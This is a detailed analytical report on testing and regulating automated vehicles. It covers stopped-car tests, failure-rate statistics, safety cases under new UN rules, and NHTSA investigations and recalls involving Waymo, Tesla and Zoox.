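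In the invented example, suppose engineers need six months to reduce the stationary-object crashes from 15 a year to 5. If the ADS is deployed immediately, there are 20 crashes in those six months, compared with 50 if human drivers continue. Deploying immediately therefore means 30 fewer crashes, provided that the company still repairs the fault in six months. If the company never repairs it, its vehicles have 40 crashes a year instead of 30, and the early advantage disappears after another three years. So even someone who cares only about total harm might support a minimum requirement, if companies need the threat of exclusion to fix such faults.

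### Waymo's average and its specific failures

Waymo has the best evidence of a low total. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers there, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer), regardless of fault.

Waymo adjusts human crash rates from police reports to match the parts of each city where its vehicles drive. It excludes freeways and corrects the injury figures for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unreported.

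The improvement varies with the type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |

The front-to-rear figure includes crashes in which another driver ran into a Waymo vehicle, so it doesn't necessarily show a weakness. Teoh and colleagues separated these from crashes in which the Waymo ran into another vehicle, in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. They read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

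In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead twice, where human drivers would have done so about 22 times. They hit a fixed object once, where human drivers would have done so six or seven times, although a difference that small could be due to chance. On these figures, Waymo's fleet, unlike the ADS in the example, does better than human drivers in the baseline scenario as well as in total.

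However, the study could miss some relevant failures, possibly including some of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. It excluded everything that happened off public roads, along with contacts that the researchers did not consider crashes, such as a parking gate's arm striking a vehicle.

Other failures cause no injury, so they do not affect the comparison. Waymo's vehicles have driven past stopped school buses, which Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls one of the most clear-cut violations there is. Waiting has no important downside. Koopman criticises Waymo for continuing to operate after the Austin school district asked it to stop.

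Children would probably not be safer with human drivers, and a supporter of the total-harm view could cite the 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes as evidence. But the company could keep its vehicles away from school bus routes at certain times without losing much of that benefit, so the reduction is a poor excuse for the violations.

Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether its vehicles are safe enough, and uses the crash comparison with human drivers only as a check after deployment. It acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", because the comparison is with the average driver. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the vehicles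 safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

People also disagree about which human drivers to use for the comparison. A New York report found that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the city's for-hire drivers, but Miller (2026) says this is wrong.

Waymo's good average safety record is not evidence about other companies' fleets. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles. In one, the vehicle hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight ahead. The news site Electrek estimated that the crash rate was nearly four times that of human drivers. That estimate is rough because the numbers are small and include very minor collisions.

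### What "non-negotiable" can mean

Human drivers sometimes hit stationary objects. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had one police-reported crash into a fixed object every 7.7 million miles and ran into the vehicle ahead once every 2.3 million miles. At that second rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would run into the vehicle ahead about once in 190 years. Neither figure matches the baseline case exactly, because fixed objects include things beside the road, the vehicle ahead may have been moving, and about half of all crashes go unreported. Still, human drivers rarely hit visible stationary objects, though they do it often enough that regulators could not reasonably demand zero such collisions from a machine.

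A requirement can be non-negotiable and still allow some failures. Koopman borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, which means that a design has to be good enough on every requirement but need not be the best possible on any. Under this approach, fewer collisions at junctions cannot make up for more collisions with stopped cars.

The simplest threshold is a maximum crash rate for the scenario, such as the rate for human drivers. The ADS in the example would fail with 15 crashes against 5 for human drivers, but would pass with 4. This threshold is easy to explain but slow to check, because such crashes are rare. It also allows for crashes caused by distracted driving, unless the regulator uses a careful driver as the reference.

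Another option is to forbid repeatable failures. If testers can repeatedly make a vehicle hit a stopped car in clear conditions, it is unfit until the company fixes the fault, even if the situation seldom occurs on the road. US practice is close to this. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design fault behind a pattern of harm and has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk. Tesla, for example, had to recall software that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Under this rule alone, a vehicle with a high crash rate but no identifiable fault can stay on the road, so a limit on total harm is also needed.

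The verdict on the ADS in the example would depend on what caused the 15 crashes. If 12 of them involved lorries parked at an angle, testers could reproduce the failure, and the company would have to repair it or keep its vehicles away from places where they might meet such lorries. If the 15 crashes had nothing in common and testers could not reproduce any of them, only a limit on the rate of such crashes would exclude the vehicle. The company would have no obvious fault to repair, and excluding the vehicle would mean 60 additional serious crashes a year for as long as the company spent looking for one.

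## What passing a test shows

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 80 km/h on a test track, brakes and comes to rest 4 m behind it. The narrowest conclusion is that the vehicle passed this run, which anyone who watched can confirm. A broader conclusion is that the vehicle's sensors, software and brakes are capable of stopping it for stationary cars at other speeds, in other positions and of other kinds. The broadest is that the vehicle is reliable in service, so that a fleet will almost never hit a stopped car in years of driving.

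Passing a test directly shows only that the vehicle passed on that run. Passengers and other road users need the vehicle to be reliable, and how strongly the test supports that conclusion depends on how many runs there were and how closely they resembled real driving.

### How many runs it takes

If a vehicle fails a share p of its approaches at random, it passes n independent runs with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n passes and no failures can work out how large p could be before such a result became unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the upper bound is

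p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, the formula gives 26%. A vehicle that hit the car in one approach out of four would still have about a 5% chance of passing all ten runs. The table applies the formula to an assumed fleet that meets 10,000 stopped vehicles a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Collisions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
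| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column is not a forecast. The true number could be zero, but the runs alone cannot rule out a number this high.

At 15 minutes a run, 30,000 runs would take about 940 eight-hour days. Even then, a collision every day would be far too many. To match human drivers in the earlier comparison, a vehicle that stops behind another once a mile could miss only one stopped vehicle in 2.3 million. Demonstrating that on a track would take about 6.9 million runs without a failure, or 590 years of eight-hour days.

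Ten runs are still enough to catch a very bad vehicle. One that fails to detect half of all stopped cars has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten. But one that fails to detect 10% of them has a 35% chance of passing, and one that fails to detect 1% has a 90% chance.

A failure is much more informative than a pass. If a vehicle hits the car once in ten runs, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at least 0.5%, which would mean 50 or more collisions a day in the assumed fleet. At the same confidence level, one collision in 300 runs implies a rate of at least 0.017%, or nearly two collisions a day. Testers can therefore reject a vehicle on far less evidence than they need to show that it is reliable, provided they have checked that nothing was wrong with the test itself. This supports using the stopped-car test as a minimum requirement, but not as proof of safety.

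### Runs that are too much alike

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent and the target cars are a fair sample of the stopped vehicles on real roads. A typical track test meets neither condition, because the same vehicle approaches the same target on the same strip of asphalt.

Suppose 5% of the stopped vehicles the fleet meets stand at an angle, and the software misses all of them. If the test car always stands straight, the vehicle passes all 300 runs, and the fleet then hits 500 vehicles a day, five times the supposed upper bound. Another 3,000 runs with the test car straight would lower the calculated bound without revealing the fault.

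A pass shows less if the manufacturer has tuned the car to the standard target. Testers use a soft dummy car so that a failed run does not wreck the vehicle, and a manufacturer can buy the same model and practise with it. Even with no intention to cheat, engineers who fix every failure they see on the track will mostly fix failures that involve that dummy. Testers can counter this by adding unannounced vehicles, such as a flatbed lorry or a car with its boot open.

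A test that uses only a few parameter values can also miss a fault. Suppose the stopped car can stand anywhere from 0 to 1.5 m from the centre of the lane, and the software fails when the distance is between 0.8 and 1.2 m. A tester who tries 0, 0.75 and 1.5 m covers both ends and the middle but misses the fault, which affects more than a quarter of the range. A tester who picked three positions at random would find it 61% of the time, and one who picked ten would find it 95% of the time. Random selection makes results harder to compare between vehicles, so a sensible test would include some fixed values and some random ones.

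A pass also applies only to the software version tested. If the manufacturer changes the braking threshold to reduce false alarms, the 300 earlier passes are weak evidence about the new version. Repeating them would take more than nine working days, which is impractical if the company releases an update every few weeks.

The difficulty grows when a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to choosing the steering and braking. Retraining such a model can alter its behaviour anywhere, whereas in conventional software engineers may be able to show that a change to lane choice did not affect obstacle detection. Japan raised concerns about these "end-to-end" systems at a UN meeting in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce,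 and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. It proposed identifying the issues first and then considering whether the rules need specific requirements.

### When the simulation is wrong

A developer can simulate ten million approaches in the time it takes to run a few hundred on a track. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 3.3 million, but that bound applies only to the simulation. If the real radar discards the echo of a car under a bridge and the simulated radar does not, the vehicle will pass every simulated run and fail on the road.

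Developers therefore compare simulated runs with real ones. Leggett and Calcroft did this with their Toyota and found good agreement. The strength of this evidence depends on what the developer compares. If the real vehicle stops 4.0 m behind the target and the simulated one stops 4.2 m behind it, the simulation probably represents the brakes and tyres well. The match is much weaker evidence that it represents detection well, because both vehicles detected the target early and neither came close to missing it.

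Track tests also cannot confirm a very low failure rate predicted by a simulation. If the predicted rate is one miss in a million approaches, 300 real runs will almost certainly produce no failures, but they would probably also produce none if the true rate were one in 10,000. A developer can check the simulation more effectively by trying to make the real vehicle fail, for example with dark cars, odd angles and nearby metal structures, and seeing whether the simulation fails under the same conditions.

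The UN negotiators took up part of this problem shortly before the June 2026 vote on the new rules for automated driving systems (ADS). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment that would make manufacturers document the purpose and limitations of each simulation tool they use. That would help an assessor who knows which questions to ask, but a manufacturer can only document the limitations it has found.

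### A vehicle that avoids the test

Published tests can also fail to work because the vehicle behaves too cautiously. Waymo's engineers tried nine scenarios designed for driver assistance and emergency braking on their driverless vehicle. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that most of the tests could not run as designed because the vehicle never got into the intended conflict.

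In one Euro NCAP scenario, a child-sized mannequin runs out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's vehicle detected the mannequin before the parked cars hid it, kept track of it and slowed down in advance. In a similar scenario with a cyclist, the sensors could see between, over and under the parked cars. The engineers had to add more vehicles, including taller ones, and block the gaps beneath them before the cyclist came as a surprise.

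In the cut-out test, the car ahead swerves and reveals a stationary one. The test needed a larger lead vehicle because Waymo's sensors could see over an ordinary car. The Toyota lost track of its target in this scenario, so the position of the sensors can matter as much as the software. In a cut-in test, the engineers reduced the other vehicle's cut-in gap from 7.5 m to 3 m to provoke an evasive response.

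The vehicle touched no target in any run of the original or modified tests. The engineers also ran a few scenarios in the dark and saw no difference in performance, mainly because lidar does not need daylight. Schnelle and colleagues conclude that regulators and rating bodies cannot apply the existing tests to an ADS unchanged, and they doubt that adapting the tests would be useful.

The results are good evidence of capability. Slowing down early is better than braking hard at the last moment, because a vehicle that slows from 50 to 35 km/h before a danger appears halves its braking distance. But the engineers work for Waymo, which chose the tests and has an interest in how others rate its vehicles.

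Some of the slowing was also less impressive than it sounds. Schnelle and colleagues describe some slow-downs as spurious, because the vehicle was unsure whether the cars beside it were parked or standing in an active lane. It also slowed for a junction on the track. To keep it at the required speed, the engineers deleted part of the junction and a stop sign from its map and covered the signs beside the road. An outside tester would have needed the company's help to do this, and the edited map meant that the test vehicle differed somewhat from the one customers ride in.

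That conclusion is convincing for tests that depend on surprise, but much less so for a stopped car in plain view, where nothing has to be hidden and slowing down early is the correct response. A tester can let the vehicle control its own approach and record whether it hits the car. A second run with an empty lane would show whether the vehicle slows down for no reason.

Waymo's safety programme uses scenario-based testing as one of several methods, with a simulated attentive driver, NIEON, as a benchmark. This makes a result more informative than a pass alone, because engineers can see whether the scenario was hard enough for a good driver to fail.

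### Estimating a crash rate before deployment

An outside assessor needs a way to test both capability and reliability without waiting for years of crash data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that treat the vehicle as a black box, so the assessor needs no access to its software.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It examines basic skills, such as following another car or responding to a cut-in, in several cases of increasing risk. The result of each case is either a crash or no crash. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic, modelled on recordings of real driving, and estimates how often it crashes.

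Dangerous events are so rare in ordinary traffic that a faithful simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Liu and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling, a statistical method in which the simulation makes dangerous events more frequent and the assessor gives each resulting crash a correspondingly smaller weight.

Suppose traffic ahead stops abruptly once every 100,000 km, and the vehicle crashes in one of every 50 such events. Its true crash rate from this cause is one per 5 million km, so a simulation of 100,000 km would almost certainly record no crashes. If the assessor makes the event 1,000 times as frequent, the same distance produces about 20 crashes. The assessor then counts each as a thousandth of a crash, which gives 0.02 crashes per 100,000 km, equal to the true rate of one per 5 million km.

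The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic. If real traffic stops abruptly twice as often as in the model, the real crash rate from abrupt stops will be twice the estimate. If the model contains no overturned lorries, the estimate will leave out crashes with them, even when the simulation makes dangerous events more frequent.

A more important limit for stationary obstacles is that Liu and colleagues aim to assess how a vehicle behaves when its systems are working without errors. In their example, a vehicle detects a cut-in accurately and then has to make the right decision. Many collisions with stopped cars begin with a detection failure, so an assessor who gives the vehicle the exact position of every simulated object would leave out the step most likely to go wrong. Track runs with real sensors are still necessary to test detection.

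Liu and colleagues defend the simple competency test by citing research in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary situations as well as rare ones, but it does not show that ordinary situations are riskier per kilometre, because the great majority of driving is ordinary too. Liu and colleagues also apply both tests to an open-source Level 4 system.

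### Prescribed tests and safety cases

Regulators must decide how much weight to give tests that can establish little by themselves. UN Regulation 157, for motorway lane keeping, prescribes a minimum set of these tests, including those for the eight ways of blocking the lane. GTR 26 and UN Regulation 185, which the World Forum adopted in June 2026, rely mainly on other evidence.

Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking the result. The manufacturer must set out its test results and other evidence in a safety case. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor them and report problems.

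A safety case for the stopped car might contain the following claims, which are invented to show how test results fit into a larger argument.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect any stopped vehicle at 150 m or more. | Track measurements with cars, lorries and motorcycles at several angles | The engineers left out a type of vehicle that the sensors miss. |
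| The software brakes for every vehicle that the sensors detect. | Millions of simulated approaches, checked against track runs | The simulation lacks an effect that occurs on real roads. |
| Software updates do not make detection or braking worse. | A repeat of the tests before each release | The new version fails in a situation that no test includes. |
| Vehicles in service begin to brake early enough. | Records of the time to collision when braking begins | The fleet has so far driven only on easy roads. |

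An auditor's job is to look for the weaknesses in the last column. A track test might support the first claim, but the auditor would still need evidence for the other three.

The new rules give the assessor considerable freedom over track tests. An amendment prepared for the June vote makes clear that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track testing apply when such testing "is conducted or required". Negotiators also added examples to some tables in the final text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Unlike approval under Regulation 157, approval under Regulation 185 therefore does not guarantee that an official has watched the vehicle stop for a car.

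The treatment of obstacles is broader than in Regulation 157 but less exact. One provision concerns "safety-relevant objects", and the draft guidance gives examples of these rather than a full list. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would add children and animals, including any under the vehicle. An annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the question.

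A requirement that covers all "safety-relevant" objects is harder to evade than a list of standard targets, because a manufacturer cannot excuse a collision with a fallen wardrobe by saying that no test included one. But the requirement does not specify the distance at which the vehicle must detect the wardrobe, so that distance has to come from the safety case.

Guidance will fill in some of the detail. The version of 13 November 2026 covers ordinary, critical and failure situations, the structure of a safety case, test environments and monitoring after deployment. It is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, which summarises an earlier draft, reports the drafters' position that guidance introduces no new requirements and that only the regulations are authoritative. The guidance will therefore not create a binding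 pass mark, even if the World Forum adopts it.

Regulation 185 is not yet law, because governments have until the end of January 2027 to object. Unless enough object to block it, it will enter into force on the day of its adoption, according to the United Nations notice. No authority can grant an approval under it before then. A country that objects is not bound by the regulation, and a country that agrees may still give notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date of entry into force. GTR 26 needed no such waiting period, but it does not affect manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

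### The case for each approach

Prescribed tests are easy to check. Laboratories, competitors and journalists can all run the same test, and a manufacturer cannot argue that its vehicle passed if it hit the dummy car. The tests also treat every company alike, including those too small or inexperienced to write a persuasive safety case. However, they cover few situations, take years to negotiate and give manufacturers a fixed target to prepare for.

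A safety case can cover everything in the operational design domain (ODD), from motorways to car parks, and an engineer can revise it when the technology changes. This flexibility appeals to those who deal with many kinds of vehicle. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the state agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, supported performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements in comments to the US government (AAMVA, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, an automated-driving researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects that rules favouring no particular technology or use will spare developers the confusion of different national approaches.

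The main weakness of a safety case is that the company with the most to gain from approval writes it. Its engineers choose the scenarios, build the simulation and decide which doubts to discuss. A good auditor can challenge them, but needs comparable skills and enough time, and a missing test is harder to spot in a long document than in a short checklist. Motoring organisations also want the UN rules to be developed further. Stefano Ammirati of the international federation FIA calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology, in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

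The two approaches already overlap. Regulation 157 requires an audit as well as tests, and in September 2026 the UN working party adopted amendments to it on safety management. China is basing its national regulation on the draft GTR but adding more detailed provisions, its representative said in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

There are strong reasons to keep a fixed test for stopped cars in clear conditions alongside the safety case. The test takes a few days on a track, and a failure is more conclusive than any document. Nearly every ODD includes stopped cars, so the usual objection that fixed tests cannot suit every vehicle has little force here. That objection is much stronger for scenarios such as motorway cut-ins, which would be irrelevant to a slow shuttle on a university campus.

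### Evidence from vehicles in service

Monitoring can provide larger samples than track testing. The assumed fleet meets 30,000 stopped vehicles in three days, as many as a track could stage in 940 days. If the fleet hits no stopped vehicles in a month, the upper bound on its failure rate falls to one in 100,000 encounters. The sample also includes the dirty, crooked and oddly shaped vehicles that testers forget.

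But other people share the risk. If the true failure rate were 1%, the fleet would have about 300 collisions in those three days, so the size of an initial deployment matters. Ten vehicles that each meet ten stopped cars a day would average one collision a day at the same failure rate, and the company could withdraw them after the first.

Companies can also learn from near misses instead of waiting for crashes. The European Commission presented research on such warning signs, known as safety performance indicators, to the UN group in October 2026. The researchers used SHRP2, a collection of recordings of American drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

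Those are good scores, but distinguishing a crash from normal driving is easier than predicting a crash. The recordings are also from human drivers, who tend to become inattentive gradually. An ADS that brakes comfortably for 999 stopped cars and fails to detect the next one may have no near misses beforehand. The indicator would be more useful for a fault that makes the system recognise every stopped car half a second late.

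Some collisions in service don't count against the system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to stop using "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because other parties cause some collisions and some are unavoidable, such as those with a person who suddenly appears. Neither reason would apply to a collision with the stopped car.

### The EU's fatality figure

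According to the recitals of the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, tests alone are not enough because these systems are complex. The manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. A safety case needs a criterion for acceptable risk, and the EU gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours.

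No test before deployment could confirm such a figure directly. Using the same statistics as for the track runs, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a thousand vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to only about 18 million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 mph. A manufacturer seeking its first approval has to calculate the figure from estimates of how often each hazard occurs, how often the system fails to deal with it and how often the result is fatal.

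The figure is also a poor guide to collisions with stopped cars. The same thousand vehicles drive 10,000 hours a day, so the EU's figure corresponds to one death in 1,000 days. If one in 1,000 low-speed collisions with a stopped car is fatal, the fleet could hit a stopped car every day and still match the figure, provided it caused no other deaths.

### The American consultation

The United States has no approval procedure in which an official examines a safety case, but NHTSA is considering what to recommend to developers. In January 2026 it requested comments on the draft GTR, including on whether the requirements and test procedures were feasible and would improve safety (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). On 31 July it opened a separate consultation on updating its voluntary guidance for ADS.

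The possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, validation with advanced testing methods, work zones, and encounters with emergency responders. A vehicle is especially likely to meet a barrier or a parked fire engine in the last two situations. A chapter on system capabilities and behavioural competencies could specify speeds and distances for stopping behind such obstacles, which were missing from NHTSA's earlier list of competencies.

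The guidance is voluntary, so a developer could legally ignore such figures. Courts, insurers and state officials could still compare a vehicle with them after a crash. NHTSA plans to release the chapters as separate drafts and then combine them. It may extend the comment period beyond July 2027, so the combined guidance is unlikely to appear before the second half of that year.

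## What authorities do when vehicles in service fail

In the United States, a driverless vehicle can carry passengers without a federal official first checking that it stops for a parked car. If it then hits one, NHTSA can investigate the vehicle's design and press for a nationwide recall. A state that issues permits for driverless vehicles can also restrict where the company operates.

### How a defect becomes a recall

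Since 1966, federal law has required manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety-related defect, even if the vehicles meet every federal standard. A defect can be in how a vehicle performs, so faulty driving software counts. It is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries. The law sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", and NHTSA can act before anyone is hurt.

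NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in complaints, news reports and the crash reports that companies must file. When it finds one, it can take these steps:

1. It opens a preliminary evaluation and requests data from the manufacturer.
2. If the data don't settle the matter, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which may include its own tests.
3. It asks for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order one and defend the order in court.
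4. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works.

Manufacturers usually announce a recall before NHTSA orders one, which is why they call their recalls voluntary. They are, however, required to answer the agency's questions. NHTSA warned Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that an incomplete or late answer could cost up to $27,168 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations.

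A company that recalls its driverless fleet owns every vehicle and can update the software remotely, so individual owners don't have to take cars to a garage. In three of the Waymo recalls described below, the whole fleet had the new software before Waymo filed its report. In those cases, the recall serves mainly as a public record of the fault and the company's fix, which NHTSA can later check.

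NHTSA cannot withdraw operating permits because it does not issue them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does, and it can restrict or suspend a permit immediately. The state tightened its rules in 2026. Police can now cite driverless cars for traffic violations, and local officials can use geofencing to limit access to an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

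### A pole, gates and chains

On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's driving system after 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Nobody had been hurt. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the agency's summary of the case, lists collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, along with apparent violations of traffic rules.

Ten days later the list had grown to 31 incidents, 11 of which came from posts and videos online. NHTSA told Waymo it was concerned that several of the vehicles had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This competent driver is close to the UN's reference driver, although US law contains no such standard for automated vehicles. The agency demanded video starting at least 30 seconds before each collision and an explanation of the system's decisions.

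One of the added incidents happened two days before the letter. On 21 May, an empty Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the company's account, which puts the crash at 11:47 a.m. and the speed at 8 mph. A vehicle at that speed needs about 3 m to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s².

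Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it explained that a collision could occur when four things were true together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path, for example during a pullover.
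- No other object near the pole would have made the vehicle steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the sensors detected the pole, but the software scored it too low. Waymo changed the software and the map, and every vehicle had both updates by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. It filed the recall report on 10 June.

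The repair was fast, but Waymo's filing does not explain how the fault reached the road. Koopman, in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suspects that the vehicle could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the combination of a pullover and a pole caused the crash. Koopman also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which is a fair question given how common poles are.

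Resolving the collisions with gates and chains took much longer. NHTSA's letter cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on software changes when the investigation began. It released the version that addressed the problem on 7 November 2024, and all vehicles had it by 26 December. The recall followed in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles.

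Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. This explanation covers almost every possible fault, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensors missed the chains or the software filtered them out. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. Two years passed between the first collision on NHTSA's list and the repair of the last vehicle.

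NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls and its analysis of the data, as Shepardson reported in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. By then the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

NHTSA also investigated Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, over needless hard braking that led to collisions. It closed the case after Zoox recalled its software and presented data showing that the update had resolved the problem.

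### Tesla's Autopilot and emergency vehicles

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. The earliest was the Culver City collision with a parked fire truck. Most of the others happened after dark, so they fall outside the baseline case, but the scenes had flashing lights, flares, cones or illuminated arrow boards.

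When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022, it had identified 16 such crashes. In those with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 100 km/h covers 222 m in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop under the assumptions of Regulation 157. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the collision.

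The investigation widened beyond emergency vehicles. By the time it closed in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. Those crashes killed 14 people. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the crashes the agency analysed, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

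Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 for a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks on driver attention, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. The update was not intended to improve the car's ability to recognise a fire truck.

Because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, missing a parked truck may be within the limits of its design, and NHTSA has no performance standard for how well a Level 2 system must detect one. The agency did have a basis for objecting to how Autopilot handled driver inattention. In 2016 guidance, it had warned that a system could pose an unreasonable risk if it failed to allow for foreseeable inattention. It found that Autopilot combined weak monitoring of the driver with permissive conditions of use.

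Simple arithmetic also supports making drivers more attentive, at least in principle. Suppose Autopilot misses one parked emergency vehicle in 100, and the driver is not watching one time in ten. If the two are independent, one approach in 1,000 ends in a crash. Halving either figure halves these crashes, but better supervision also helps with every other kind of object that the software misses, although this remedy is not available for driverless vehicles.

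Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. It maintains that the driver is responsible whenever Autopilot is on. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query because updated cars had continued to crash and the agency's initial tests had raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Later investigations of Tesla have come closer to testing what the system itself can do. In October 2024, after reports of four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, NHTSA began examining whether the more advanced assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can detect and respond to reduced visibility such as fog, glare and dust. A year later it opened an investigation into the same system running red lights and entering opposing lanes.

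NHTSA also investigated Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon", which lets an owner call a parked car by phone, after some cars hit posts or parked cars. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 17 reports of low-speed impacts and shows that the agency closed the case in April 2026, after 15 months.

Tesla treats its robotaxis as automated vehicles rather than driver assistance, so no driver is responsible for avoiding an obstacle the system fails to detect. The 17 mph collision with a fixed object mentioned earlier was one of their crashes in Austin. Federal crash reports include the speed, place and injuries, but through 2025 Tesla withheld the narrative section as confidential. Without it, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the object was in plain view.

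### Closed freeway lanes

A lane closed with cones is a blocked lane, even if a car can fit between the cones. In April 2026 six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

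Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the system had prioritised other hazards, the vehicle may have treated the closed lane as an escape route. Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed the report on 17 June, so NHTSA recorded the freeway restriction as an interim measure.

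Freeway service resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo vehicle tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the vehicle to slow it down.

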